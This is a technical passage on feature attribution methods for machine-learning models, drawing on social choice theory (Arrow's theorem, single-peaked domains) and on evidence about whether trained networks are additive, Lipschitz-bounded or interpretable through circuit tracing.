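Taimeskhanov and Garreau start with functions so simple that the right attribution scores might seem obvious, then extend those scores to other models. Each simple function outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. For example, a lender might approve only applicants whose income lies in $(a,b]$ and whose age lies in $(c,d]$, with both features scaled to run from 0 to 1.

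In the main example, income scores $d-c$, the width of the age range, if the applicant's income is in the required range and 0 otherwise. If the age range is wide, almost everyone meets the age condition, so meeting the income condition matters more. Similarly, age scores $b-a$ if the applicant's age is in the required range and 0 otherwise.

They first consider a simpler rule that gives a feature 1 if its value lies in the box's range for that feature, but reject it because it ignores magnitude. The rule also violates linearity. If we cut the box in two along the age axis, income gets 1 from each half, for a total of 2, but only 1 from the whole box. Under the rule with lengths, the attributions from the two halves add up to the attribution from the whole box.

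A decision tree is a weighted sum of boxes, so linearity immediately gives its scores. For a continuous model, Taimeskhanov and Garreau approximate the function with smaller and smaller boxes. They also assume that if a sequence of models approaches $f$ uniformly, the scores approach those of $f$. With two features, the result is

$$\phi_1(f) = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy, \qquad \phi_2(f) = \int_0^1 f(y, x_2)\,dy.$$

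Each score is the average output with one feature fixed. In general, choosing scores for boxes defines a weighting of the input space, and a model's score is the integral of its output under that weighting. For a ReLU network with positive weightings, this integral is the sum, over the linear pieces, of each piece's weight times the output at its centre of mass.

Besides failing completeness, this construction can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. For $f = x_2$, it gives $x_1$ a score of $\tfrac12$. Subtracting each box's area from its score fixes this. The new scores are the functions $f_{\{1\}}$ and $f_{\{2\}}$ from the decomposition above, and they agree with SHAP on additive models when the features are independent and uniform. But they leave out interactions. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the output differs from the average by $\tfrac34$. Each feature gets $\tfrac14$, and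 the remaining $\tfrac14$ goes to neither.

The scores for boxes determine the extension uniquely, but the framework does little to limit which scores can be chosen. By a theorem of Riesz and Markov, every linear method that is continuous in this sense is a weighted integral. SHAP therefore fits the framework, but IG does not, because a tiny ripple in the function can change its scores greatly.

The right scores for a box are not obvious either. For an input inside a two-feature box with sides of length $\tfrac12$, the original rule gives each feature $\tfrac12$, the corrected rule gives $\tfrac14$, and SHAP with uniform, independent features gives $\tfrac38$. Each of the box's two conditions matters only if the other holds, so the box is itself an interaction, and choosing its scores already means deciding how to divide credit for interactions.

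## Domain restrictions in social choice and how far the comparison goes

Social choice theory studies rules for turning several people's preferences into one decision. In voting, the domain is a set of profiles, each listing how every voter ranks the alternatives. Since the 1940s, theorists have examined what happens to their results when the domain shrinks, so their work is an obvious guide to the role of model classes in attribution.

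### Arrow's theorem and the cycle in its proof

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that turns a profile into one social ranking, perhaps with ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his other conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings the voters could have.
- Unanimity: if every voter prefers A to B, so does society.
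- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks A against B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become society's.

With three or more alternatives, no rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. Arrow included the first condition because whoever chooses the rule must do so before learning the voters' preferences, so the domain should contain every profile that person can't yet rule out. Günther and colleagues interpret the model class in the same way.

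In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described a preference profile for which majority voting doesn't produce a ranking. Three voters rank the alternatives ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst. Two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

The same three rankings appear in the proof of Arrow's theorem. Say that a group of voters controls the outcome if society prefers one alternative to another whenever everyone in the group does. By unanimity, the group of all voters controls the outcome. Now split a controlling group in two. Let the first part rank the alternatives ABC, the second part BCA, and everyone outside the group CAB.

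The whole group prefers B to C, so society does too. If society also prefers A to C, it agrees with the first part against everyone else. If it doesn't, it ranks C at least as high as A, so it prefers B to A and agrees with the second part against everyone else. Further profiles, together with unanimity and independence, extend this result to every pair of alternatives, so a smaller group controls the outcome. Repeating the split leaves a single voter, who is a dictator.

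Each step of the proof requires the domain to contain particular preference profiles, just as the uniqueness proofs for attribution require the model class to contain particular auxiliary functions. Le Breton and Weymark (2002) point out in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* that a restricted domain may not contain those profiles.

### Removing the cycle

Duncan Black found the most famous such restriction in 1948. Suppose A, B and C are a low, a medium and a high tax rate. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter likes rates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. The rankings ACB and CAB violate this because they put the medium rate last. The other four, ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA, are single-peaked.

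If every voter has one of these four rankings, majority preferences can't form a cycle. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives a short proof from the fact that any two majorities share a voter. In Condorcet's cycle, one majority prefers C to A and another prefers A to B. A voter in both would have the ranking CAB, which the domain excludes. The reverse cycle would need a voter with the ranking ACB, which is also excluded.

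With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so majority voting produces a ranking, and its top alternative is the favourite of the median voter. With an even number, ties can prevent majority voting from producing a ranking. For example, if there are two voters, one with the ranking BAC and the other with CBA, then A ties with C and C ties with B, but both voters prefer B to A.

Condorcet's profile isn't single-peaked however the alternatives are ordered on a line, as Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. Whichever alternative is in the middle, one of the three voters ranks it last.

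Amartya Sen identified a more general condition in 1966. The six strict rankings of three alternatives form two cycles, one consisting of ABC, BCA and CAB and the other of ACB, CBA and BAC. To prevent both, the domain must exclude at least one ranking from each. Any two rankings chosen this way put one alternative in the same position, and no other ranking puts it there. Excluding them therefore means that some alternative is never first, never second or never last, which is Sen's condition. Single-peaked preferences are the case in which the middle alternative is never last.

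Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, give a different example, from the 2002 French presidential election. Polls suggested that nearly everyone ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or last among the three main candidates. If nobody had ranked him second, majority preferences could not have formed a cycle, however polarised the voters were.

### Rules that voters cannot manipulate

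A rule that picks a single winner is strategy-proof if no voter can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that on the unrestricted domain, if at least three alternatives can win, only dictatorships are strategy-proof.

Single-peaked preferences again avoid the problem. Suppose three housemates want the thermostat at 17, 19 and 24 degrees, and the rule picks the median, 19. The housemate who wants 24 gains nothing by asking for 30, because the median stays at 19. Asking for less than 19 would only lower the temperature. If the rule took the average instead, asking for 30 would raise the temperature from 20 to 22.

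Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that many other rules are also strategy-proof. He considered rules that treat voters equally and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. When the line is fixed in advance, the strategy-proof rules of this kind are exactly those that take the median of the $n$ reported favourites and $n-1$ fixed values. For the housemates, placing one fixed value at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median. Placing both at the bottom gives the lowest favourite, 17, and placing both at 20 gives 20.

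The domain of profiles with a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other by a majority, lies between the unrestricted domain and the single-peaked one. Elkind and colleagues report Campbell and Kelly's theorem that, on this domain with an odd number of voters, any strategy-proof, non-dictatorial rule under which every alternative can win must elect the Condorcet winner. So as the domain shrinks, the number of suitable rules goes from none to exactly one to many. Redekop's cost-sharing example showed the step from one to many for attribution, where a smaller class admitted a second method.

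### Narrower domains that do not help

Economists hoped that ordinary economic preferences would also be restricted enough to avoid Arrow's theorem. Suppose a town must choose amounts of two public goods, such as parks and libraries. Every voter prefers more of either good and never considers a mixture of two equally good bundles worse than either one. These assumptions exclude many rankings.

These restrictions don't exclude enough preferences to avoid Arrow's theorem. Among the bundles $(1,4)$, $(2,2)$ and $(4,1)$, a voter who adds the two amounts ranks $(2,2)$ last, because its total is 4 and the others' is 5. A voter who wants a balance can rank it first. Voters can rank these three bundles in any order, so Arrow's theorem applies to the three alone and implies that one voter is a dictator over them.

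The same is true of $(2,2)$, $(4,1)$ and $(8,\tfrac12)$. The two triples share a pair of bundles that voters can disagree on, so they must have the same dictator. Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite showed in 1979 that chains of triples that overlap in this way connect all the pairs voters can disagree on. In each remaining pair, one bundle has at least as much of both goods and more of one, so every voter prefers it and the dictator gets their way there too.

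Le Breton and Weymark find that some version of Arrow's theorem typically holds on economic domains, except when the alternatives lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked. In one simple case from their survey, each voter values the goods at a fixed exchange rate. With two goods, society can satisfy Arrow's conditions by adopting the preferences of the voter with the median rate. With three goods, one number no longer describes a voter's preferences, and the conditions conflict.

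They also conflict when each voter's utility is a sum of separate functions of the components of an alternative. The corresponding restriction for attribution is to additive models, where completeness, dummy and linearity allow only one list of scores. Restrictions of the same mathematical form can therefore resolve one problem but not the other.

Suppose all voters give the same answers to a questionnaire that compares finitely many pairs of bundles of public goods, and the domain contains every continuous preference that fits those answers and prefers a bundle with more of everything. Redekop proved that Arrow's conditions still conflict, however long the questionnaire is. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to establish a restriction by testing. The auditor with a thousand gradients faced a similar problem, because finitely many observations of a model can also leave too many possibilities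 open.

Domains can also be very small and still force a dictatorship. *Dictatorial domains* (Aswal, Chatterji and Sen, 2003) proves that on any linked domain, the only strategy-proof rules that elect any candidate whom all voters rank first are dictatorships. A domain is linked if the candidates can be listed so that the first two are connected and each later candidate is connected to at least two earlier ones. Two candidates are connected if some ranking in the domain puts them first and second and another puts them second and first.

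With ten candidates, a linked domain can have as few as 34 of the roughly 3.6 million possible rankings: two for the first pair and four for each of the other eight candidates. The single-peaked domain for a fixed line has 512 rankings, yet it allows all of Moulin's rules. It isn't linked, because each candidate is connected only to those next to it on the line. The number of cases a restriction excludes is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help.

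Avoiding dictatorship doesn't guarantee a good rule, either. *A Taxonomy of Non-Dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* (Chatterji and Zeng, 2022) studies a family of domains that have a non-dictatorial strategy-proof rule exactly when they satisfy the "unique seconds" property. A domain has this property if, for some candidate $a$, every voter who ranks $a$ first ranks the same candidate $b$ second.

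One rule that uses this property elects voter 1's favourite unless that favourite is $a$, in which case voter 2 chooses between $a$ and $b$. Voter 1 can't get a better result by lying. The rule is technically not a dictatorship, but it is close to one because voter 1 always gets a first or second choice.

### Majority rule and real electorates

Dasgupta and Maskin ask which rule works on the most domains, rather than which rules work on a given domain. They require unanimity, equal treatment of voters and equal treatment of candidates. They also require that removing losing candidates never change the winner, and that the rule pick a single winner except in cases such as exact ties. No rule meets all these requirements on the unrestricted domain.

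They illustrate the requirement about losing candidates with 100 voters. Of these, 47 have the ranking $xyzw$, 49 have $yzxw$ and 4 have $wxyz$. Plurality voting counts only first choices, so $y$ beats $x$ by 49 to 47. If $w$ withdraws, $x$ wins by 51 to 49. Majority rule elects $x$ in both cases, because 51 voters prefer $x$ to $y$ whether or not $w$ stands.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if any rule meets all the requirements on some domain, majority rule does too. They also prove that if another rule picks a different winner from majority rule somewhere on a domain where majority rule works, leaving aside exceptional cases such as ties, then there is a domain where majority rule works and the other rule fails. For example, the Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking, works only if at least four of the six rankings of every three candidates are missing, while majority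 rule can work with only two missing.

*Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) adds strategy-proofness to the list of requirements. Majority rule is then the only rule that meets the requirements on any domain where some rule meets them. A town that accepts these requirements can choose majority rule without knowing which domain its voters belong to, as long as some rule meets the requirements on that domain.

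Neither the gradient nor SHAP has this kind of robustness, since each is more informative than the other on some model classes. Someone choosing between them needs to know something about the model first.

Elkind and colleagues cite five studies from 1970 to 1998 which suggest that majority cycles are rare in real elections. This supports the use of majority rule, but it doesn't show that voters' preferences are single-peaked. For instance, if more than half of the voters share a ranking, there is no cycle, however the others rank the candidates.

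Exact single-peakedness is also a strong assumption for a large electorate, since one unusual voter can violate it. Dasgupta and Maskin's examples describe tendencies. They think that in the 2000 US election, an Al Gore supporter would most likely not have ranked Pat Buchanan above George W. Bush, who was ideologically closer to Gore. Some Gore supporters may still have done so.

Majority rule is robust to a few such voters. Suppose 5% of an electorate has the excluded ranking CAB. Condorcet's cycle then becomes possible, but only these voters can belong to both the majority that prefers C to A and the majority that prefers A to B. If both majorities were larger than 52.5%, they would overlap by more than 5%, so a cycle can occur only if at least one of the two votes is close. By contrast, the gradient of a nearly linear function can be completely wrong however small the departure from linearity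 is.

### Matching the parts

Attribution and voting theory have several parts in common:

| Social choice | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Profile of rankings | Model, with its input and baseline |
| Domain | Model class |
| Voting rule | Attribution method |
| Social ranking or winner | List of scores |
| Equal treatment of candidates | Symmetry |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Linearity |

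Strategy-proofness has no obvious place in the table because features have no preferences to misreport. A developer can design a model whose scores look fair, as Slack and colleagues did, but this differs from strategic voting because the developer controls the whole model, while a voter controls only one ranking in the profile.

The last row matters most, because both axioms are relational. For example, a second profile might have the rankings BAC, CAB and BCA. Each voter ranks A against C as the corresponding voter in Condorcet's profile does, so independence requires society to rank A against C the same way in both profiles, even though the voters rank B differently.

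Economists soon objected to this requirement, much as people object to attribution axioms that involve functions nobody trained. Ian Little argued in 1952 that if tastes change, we should expect a new social ranking, but it needn't have any particular relation to the old one. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson likewise wanted to rank alternatives for the preferences people actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Arrow's theorem doesn't limit this approach, because the approach drops the conditions that connect different profiles.

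Other impossibility theorems do apply to a single profile. In 1976, Parks, and separately Kemp and Ng, replaced independence with a condition that compares pairs of alternatives within one profile. If every voter's preference between $x$ and $y$ matches their preference between $z$ and $w$, society must rank the two pairs the same way. Neyman's version of Shapley's theorem similarly takes all its auxiliary games from the one game we want to explain.

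Samuelson ridiculed the single-profile condition because it ignores everything except preferences. Suppose one policy moves money from a rich person to a poor one, and another does the reverse. If the same people support each policy, the condition requires society to judge them alike. The Shapley value's symmetry axiom can hide differences in a similar way, as it does for the two features of $x_1^2x_2$.

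Independence and linearity also restrict different things. Independence limits the information a rule may use, so opinions about B can't affect the ranking of A against C. Linearity fixes how the scores for a sum relate to the scores for its parts. Young's strong monotonicity is arguably a closer match for independence, because it lets a player's score depend only on that player's own contributions. Voters and researchers can reject either restriction because the information it excludes seems relevant.

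### Where the comparison breaks down

Arrow's theorem shows that no suitable rule exists, but complete and linear attribution methods do exist on all the model classes considered so far. The Shapley value with a single baseline is one, because its formula needs only the model's outputs. The random-guessing theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows instead that the scores can fail to reveal how a model behaves.

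A closer parallel in voting is inferring voters' preferences from an election result. Suppose all three voters in one town have the ranking BAC, and all three in another have BCA. Both towns elect B, but everyone prefers A to C in the first and C to A in the second. Someone who knows only the winner can't tell whether A or C was more popular.

Both profiles are single-peaked on the line A, B, C, so restricting the domain to single-peaked profiles, which prevents majority cycles, does not help with this question. A domain restriction helps only if any two remaining profiles with the same winner also give the same answer. Similarly, a model class helps attribution only if any two of its models with the same scores give the same answer, whether or not the axioms are compatible.

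Some attribution results do resemble Arrow's. For example, Fokkema and colleagues found that recourse and continuity conflict, and as in voting, a restriction can remove the conflict.

Another difference is that election organisers can't assign preferences to voters, and they choose the voting rule before they see the ballots. A developer can choose the model class in advance, for example by training an additive model. An auditor with access to a finished network can test it on new inputs before deciding how to explain it.

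Voters' preferences aren't completely fixed, though. Political theorists such as Miller have suggested that deliberation can make preferences single-peaked, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and colleagues (2013) that it sometimes has this kind of effect. People who talk about an issue may come to agree on the main dimension of disagreement, even if they still want different outcomes.

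A profile is also easier to check than a network. It is a finite list of rankings, and Elkind and colleagues describe a linear-time algorithm that determines whether some line makes all of them single-peaked, without knowing the line beforehand. A network with many continuous inputs has no finite list of outputs to check, so researchers have to establish its class from its weights, architecture or training.

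The two fields also differ in whether a small domain leaves a unique answer. On single-peaked profiles, Moulin's rules all meet the same requirements but can disagree, so the housemates still have to choose between 17, 19 and 20 degrees. On additive models with a single baseline, the attribution methods that satisfy the axioms all give the same answer.

Additive models are better compared to an election with two candidates, where majority rule, plurality voting and the Borda count always agree. The choice between these rules matters only with three or more candidates. Similarly, IG and the Shapley value agree on additive models, so a theorem that singles out one of them matters only for models on which they differ.

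### Retrained models as voters

Caraker and colleagues looked for a theorem that would cover both Arrow's result and their own theorem about feature rankings and retraining. In their common framework, voters and trained models are both "instances", and each instance has a ranking of the alternatives. The alternatives are candidates in Arrow's theorem and features in theirs. An aggregation rule assigns one ranking to each set of instances.

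The framework covers both cases, but it makes the paper's own theorem almost trivial, because no single ranking can agree with two models that disagree. Arrow's theorem is much deeper because it shows that no suitable rule exists even when the social ranking can change with the voters' preferences.

Caraker and colleagues therefore conclude that the two theorems are analogous but have no substantial common generalization. They suggest that another theorem of Sen's, from 1970, may be a closer match. Sen showed that giving each person the final say over some private matters can conflict with unanimity. Caraker and colleagues propose, only as an analogy, that each trained model might have a similar "right" to determine how its own features are ranked, and that these rights conflict when the models disagree.

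Arrow's theorem applies directly to a slightly different task, merging the rankings from several retrained models into one. Suppose three models rank income, savings and debt in the three orders of Condorcet's cycle. If each model gets one vote, a majority ranks income above savings, savings above debt, and debt above income. Another method could avoid the cycle, but if it has to handle every possible set of rankings, it violates one of Arrow's other conditions.

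The averaging method that Caraker and colleagues recommend avoids this problem because it uses the sizes of the importance scores as well as their order. Suppose each model gives its top feature 5, its second 3 and its last 1. In the cyclic example, every feature then averages 3, so the three tie. Averaging always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and the order of two features depends only on their own scores.

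Arrow excluded information of this kind because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. This objection is weaker for models that predict the same quantity in the same units. An average absolute SHAP score of 5 points means the same thing in each of three credit models, so an analyst can average the scores without first converting them to a common scale.

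## Whether trained networks belong to the favourable classes

A theorem about additive, smooth or shallow models helps a user only if the trained network belongs to that class or comes close to it. The architecture determines which functions a network can compute, and training picks one of them. For example, a ReLU network can compute very jagged functions, but training may still produce one that is almost linear. The architecture sometimes guarantees that a network belongs to a class or rules it out, but otherwise the evidence has to come from the trained network.

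### Transformers and additive models

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers cannot be additive in the words of a text, except in trivial cases such as constant functions. An additive model here gives each word a weight, which may depend on the word's position, and adds these up.

The proof uses texts that repeat a single word. An attention layer averages the vectors that represent the words, using weights that sum to 1. If all the words are the same, the average is the same for one copy as for ten, and so is the network's output. An additive model's output would change with each copy.

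The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each word's position and could in principle let a real transformer count the copies. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size still couldn't learn to undo the averaging for every text. To test this, they trained ordinary transformers on texts from a ten-word vocabulary, with labels drawn from a linear model. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant however many times the word "perfect" was repeated, while simple fully connected networks roughly learned the linear rule. The test is demanding because random texts almost never consist of one repeated word.

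The theorem also depends on comparing texts of different lengths. If we ignore normalization layers, a transformer can be linear on texts of one fixed length $n$, because attending equally to all the words computes an average, and $n$ times the average is the sum. Attribution methods often replace absent words with a mask token instead of deleting them, which keeps the length fixed, so the theorem doesn't show that additive explanations must fail on masked texts.

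Leemann and colleagues propose a different surrogate, meaning a simple model that imitates the network's outputs. Their surrogate, SLALOM, gives each word a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and its output is a weighted average of the values:

$$F(t) = \frac{\sum_i e^{s(t_i)}\,v(t_i)}{\sum_i e^{s(t_i)}}.$$

Suppose "great" has value 2 and weight $e^s = 3$, while "film" has value 0 and weight 1. Then "great film" scores $6/4 = 1.5$. Adding "fine", with value 1 and weight 1, lowers the score to $7/5 = 1.4$, but "fine" scores 1 on its own, so one number per word can't describe both effects.

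Transformers can represent any SLALOM model, and for a vocabulary of ten words, 19 queries are enough to recover all the model's parameters. In tests on BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, SLALOM predicted the network's output after up to ten random words were removed from a text. Its error was up to 70% lower than the closest competitor's. On a test that deletes the highest-ranked words first, however, it only matched SHAP on average.

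### How many interactions language models use

A trained network can be much simpler than its architecture allows. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, mask random sets of words and look for a few interactions that predict the outputs. If $f(S)$ is the output when the network sees only the words in $S$, then

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T),$$

where each coefficient $F(T)$ belongs to one set of words $T$. With $n$ words there are $2^n$ coefficients, and together they fit any function exactly. The question is how few are enough.

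Kang and colleagues measure fit by $R^2$, the share of the output's variation across 10,000 random masks that the surrogate explains. The table compares SPEX with the best linear surrogate for the shortest and longest inputs in each task.

| Task and model | Input size | Coefficients found | $R^2$, SPEX | $R^2$, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
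| | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions on a paragraph (DROP), Llama-3.2-3B | 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Questions on several articles (HotpotQA), Llama-3.2-3B | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

So these models are not additive, even on masked texts of a fixed length. For example, in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds the joint effect of "never" and "fails", which methods that score single words miss.

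The low counts for long inputs are weaker evidence of simplicity than they look, because SPEX can find interactions only by assuming that few of them matter. For the longest reviews, the unexplained 29% of the variation could come from many small interactions.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that the interactions are also hierarchical, meaning that a large coefficient for a set of words usually comes with large coefficients for its subsets. When they dropped one word at a time from the sets with the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the resulting sets also had coefficients among the largest. ProxySPEX uses this pattern by fitting boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, and it needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for an equally good fit. They tested it on DistilBERT, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters and the image-text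 model CLIP, with inputs of 60 to 512 features. On the two tasks where they checked, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the full fit.

Part of this hierarchy comes from the choice of coefficients. For example, three words might add 1 to the output only when all three are present, as in the unanimity game from Shapley's proof. This game has eight coefficients, one for each subset of the three words, all of size $\tfrac18$. It therefore looks perfectly hierarchical, even though any one or two of the words have no effect without the rest. The pattern is still useful for finding interactions, but it doesn't show that smaller groups of words matter separately. Butler and colleagues also found that boosted trees do worse on artificial functions without the hierarchy.

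Later studies instead define interactions as effects that appear when all the words in a set are present or when any of them is. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of these interactions reproduce a language model's outputs on all masked versions of an input with very little error. Checking every masked version is feasible only for a few words. With ten words, 3% of the 1,024 possible sets is about 30. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also finds errors concentrated around zero across several models.

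*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which few interactions should matter. One is that the network does not rely on interactions among very many words, and another is that its average response falls steadily as more words are masked. The paper finds the expected pattern in models with up to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

A good fit also does not show that people can understand the interactions. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX often picks out the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering a question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked which text was necessary but not how its parts combine, and that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

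A model with few interactions isn't necessarily additive. Suppose the output is 1 when two words are both present or both absent, and $-1$ when only one is present. A single coefficient describes this function, but the Shapley value gives both words zero, because each word lowers the output by 2 when added first and raises it by 2 when added second. For such models, the evidence favours methods that score groups of words, like the *n*-Shapley Values of Bordt and von Luxburg, over methods that score single words.

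### Networks with a known Lipschitz bound

Developers can also build a network so that it must belong to a class. The most developed example is building networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the inputs change. Every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention is Lipschitz, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such work, but finding a useful constant is hard.

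Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid upper bound on the network's constant, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer multiplies $x_1$ by 10 and $x_2$ by 0.1, and the next multiplies $x_1$ by 0.1 and $x_2$ by 10. Each layer has constant 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave the input unchanged and have constant 1.

A classifier's robustness depends on both its Lipschitz constant and how far the winning class is ahead. The constant alone means little, because dividing all the outputs by 100 also divides the constant by 100 and changes no decisions. If no output can change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, a lead of $m$ cannot disappear within a distance of $m/(2L)$. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps in the same class under any change within a given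 radius.

Training a network to have large leads lowers its accuracy. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) trains two networks with Lipschitz constant 1 on CIFAR-10. One reaches 91.5% ordinary accuracy, while the other, trained for robustness, reaches 74% ordinary accuracy and 64.3% certified accuracy. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), a network with 81.6% ordinary accuracy has 70.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach to a billion parameters and describes poor performance on large datasets such as ImageNet as the main criticism of the approach.

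Language models lose far more accuracy under a tight Lipschitz bound. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports a transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 that predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of $10^{264}$. The network's true sensitivity may be much lower, but a bound that large is too loose to rule out anything of practical interest.

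Where a useful bound on the Lipschitz constant exists, it guarantees that any counterfactual is at least a certain distance from the input, without any attribution. The bound provides less support for using gradients as explanations. Günther and colleagues connect their theorem on gradients to reports that robust image models, including networks with Lipschitz constant 1, have gradients that people find easier to interpret. But their theorem also requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes, which a Lipschitz constant does not provide.

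### What closeness to a simple model is worth

Most networks won't belong exactly to a simple class, but they may be close to a member of one. Suppose a network $f$ and a simple model $g$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all $2^n$ mixtures of the input and a single baseline. Let $h = f - g$, and write $h(S)$ for its value when the features in $S$ come from the input and the rest from the baseline. By linearity, the gap between the two Shapley values is the Shapley value of $h$:

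$$\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S\,\bigl[h(S \cup \{i\}) - h(S)\bigr].$$

The weights $w_S$ are the probabilities from the Shapley formula, so they sum to 1. Both terms in the bracket lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so each feature's score differs by at most $2\varepsilon$, the bound mentioned earlier for SHAP. We can't improve this bound, since $h$ could equal $\varepsilon$ whenever feature $i$ comes from the input and $-\varepsilon$ otherwise.

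We can also solve some end-tasks directly from the closeness of $f$ to $g$. If $g$ is additive, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and switching income from its baseline to its actual value adds 0.3 to $g$, then the same switch adds between 0.2 and 0.4 to $f$, regardless of which other features have already been switched.

$R^2$ measures average error, but $\varepsilon$ is a worst case over $2^n$ mixtures. An $R^2$ of 0.71 means that the typical error is about 54% of the output's standard deviation. Even a very small average error doesn't guarantee accurate Shapley values. Suppose there are 20 features and the surrogate is exact except on the intact input, where it is off by 10. The root-mean-square error over all masks is only about 0.01, but every Shapley value is off by 0.5, because the Shapley formula gives the intact input much more weight than random masking does.

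With long texts, random masks rarely test inputs near the original. If each of 500 words has an even chance of staying, nearly every mask keeps between 215 and 285 of them. A good $R^2$ still gives a guarantee for the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all sets of other features equally. The error in the Banzhaf value is at most twice the root-mean-square error of the fit.

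Another option is to estimate the gap and correct for it. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) fits a simple proxy $g$, such as boosted trees, computes its scores exactly and adds an estimate of the scores of $f - g$, the difference between the network and the proxy. By linearity, the exact scores of $g$ and $f - g$ add up to those of the network, so the proxy doesn't have to be accurate, though a closer one leaves less to estimate. Linearity is useful here even to someone who cares about only one network, because the second function is a computational tool.

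IG has no guarantee like the $2\varepsilon$ bound, as the earlier ripple example showed. Adding $\varepsilon\sin(k(x_1-x_2))$ to a model changes its IG scores at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ by $(\varepsilon k, -\varepsilon k)$, which is $(1,-1)$ for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $k = 100$.

A limit on curvature gives IG a weaker guarantee. It requires $f$ and $g$ to be close everywhere between baseline and input, not just at the mixtures. Suppose the slope of $h$ in feature $i$ is $s > 0$ at some point and changes by at most $M$ per unit of that feature. Moving the feature by $t$ then changes $h$ by at least $st - Mt^2/2$, but the change can't exceed $2\varepsilon$. With $t = 2\sqrt{\varepsilon/M}$, this gives

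$$s \le 2\sqrt{\varepsilon M},$$

provided there is room to move that far. The same argument covers negative slopes. The IG score of a feature that changes by 1 between baseline and input therefore shifts by at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon M}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 1$, the bound is 0.2, ten times the bound for the Shapley value. A ReLU network has no finite $M$ at its kinks, so this bound doesn't cover it.

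### Replacing the network with a simpler model

Some researchers avoid the question of how to attribute a complicated function's output by building a replacement model for which the answer is unambiguous. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) does this for an 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with MLP layers, which process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has millions of units, but only a small number are active at any one time, and people can often interpret them. (The researchers call these units features, but they are parts of the model, not of the input.)

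For each prompt, they then freeze the attention weights and normalization factors at their values on that prompt, and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. The signal into each unit is now a linear sum of contributions from words, earlier units and error terms, so these contributions are the attributions. An attribution graph shows them as arrows leading from the prompt to the output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to a model that also reads images.

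Freezing removes the ambiguity by fixing in advance which factor gets the credit for an interaction. Attention multiplies a weight by a vector, much like the product $x_1x_2$. At $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, IG and the Shapley value both give each factor $\tfrac12$. If we freeze $x_1$ at 1, the function becomes linear in $x_2$, and $x_2$ receives the full attribution of 1.

In one example, a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission made the graphs essentially useless. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly correct the omission by explaining the attention weights through interactions between units and adding the results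 to the graphs.

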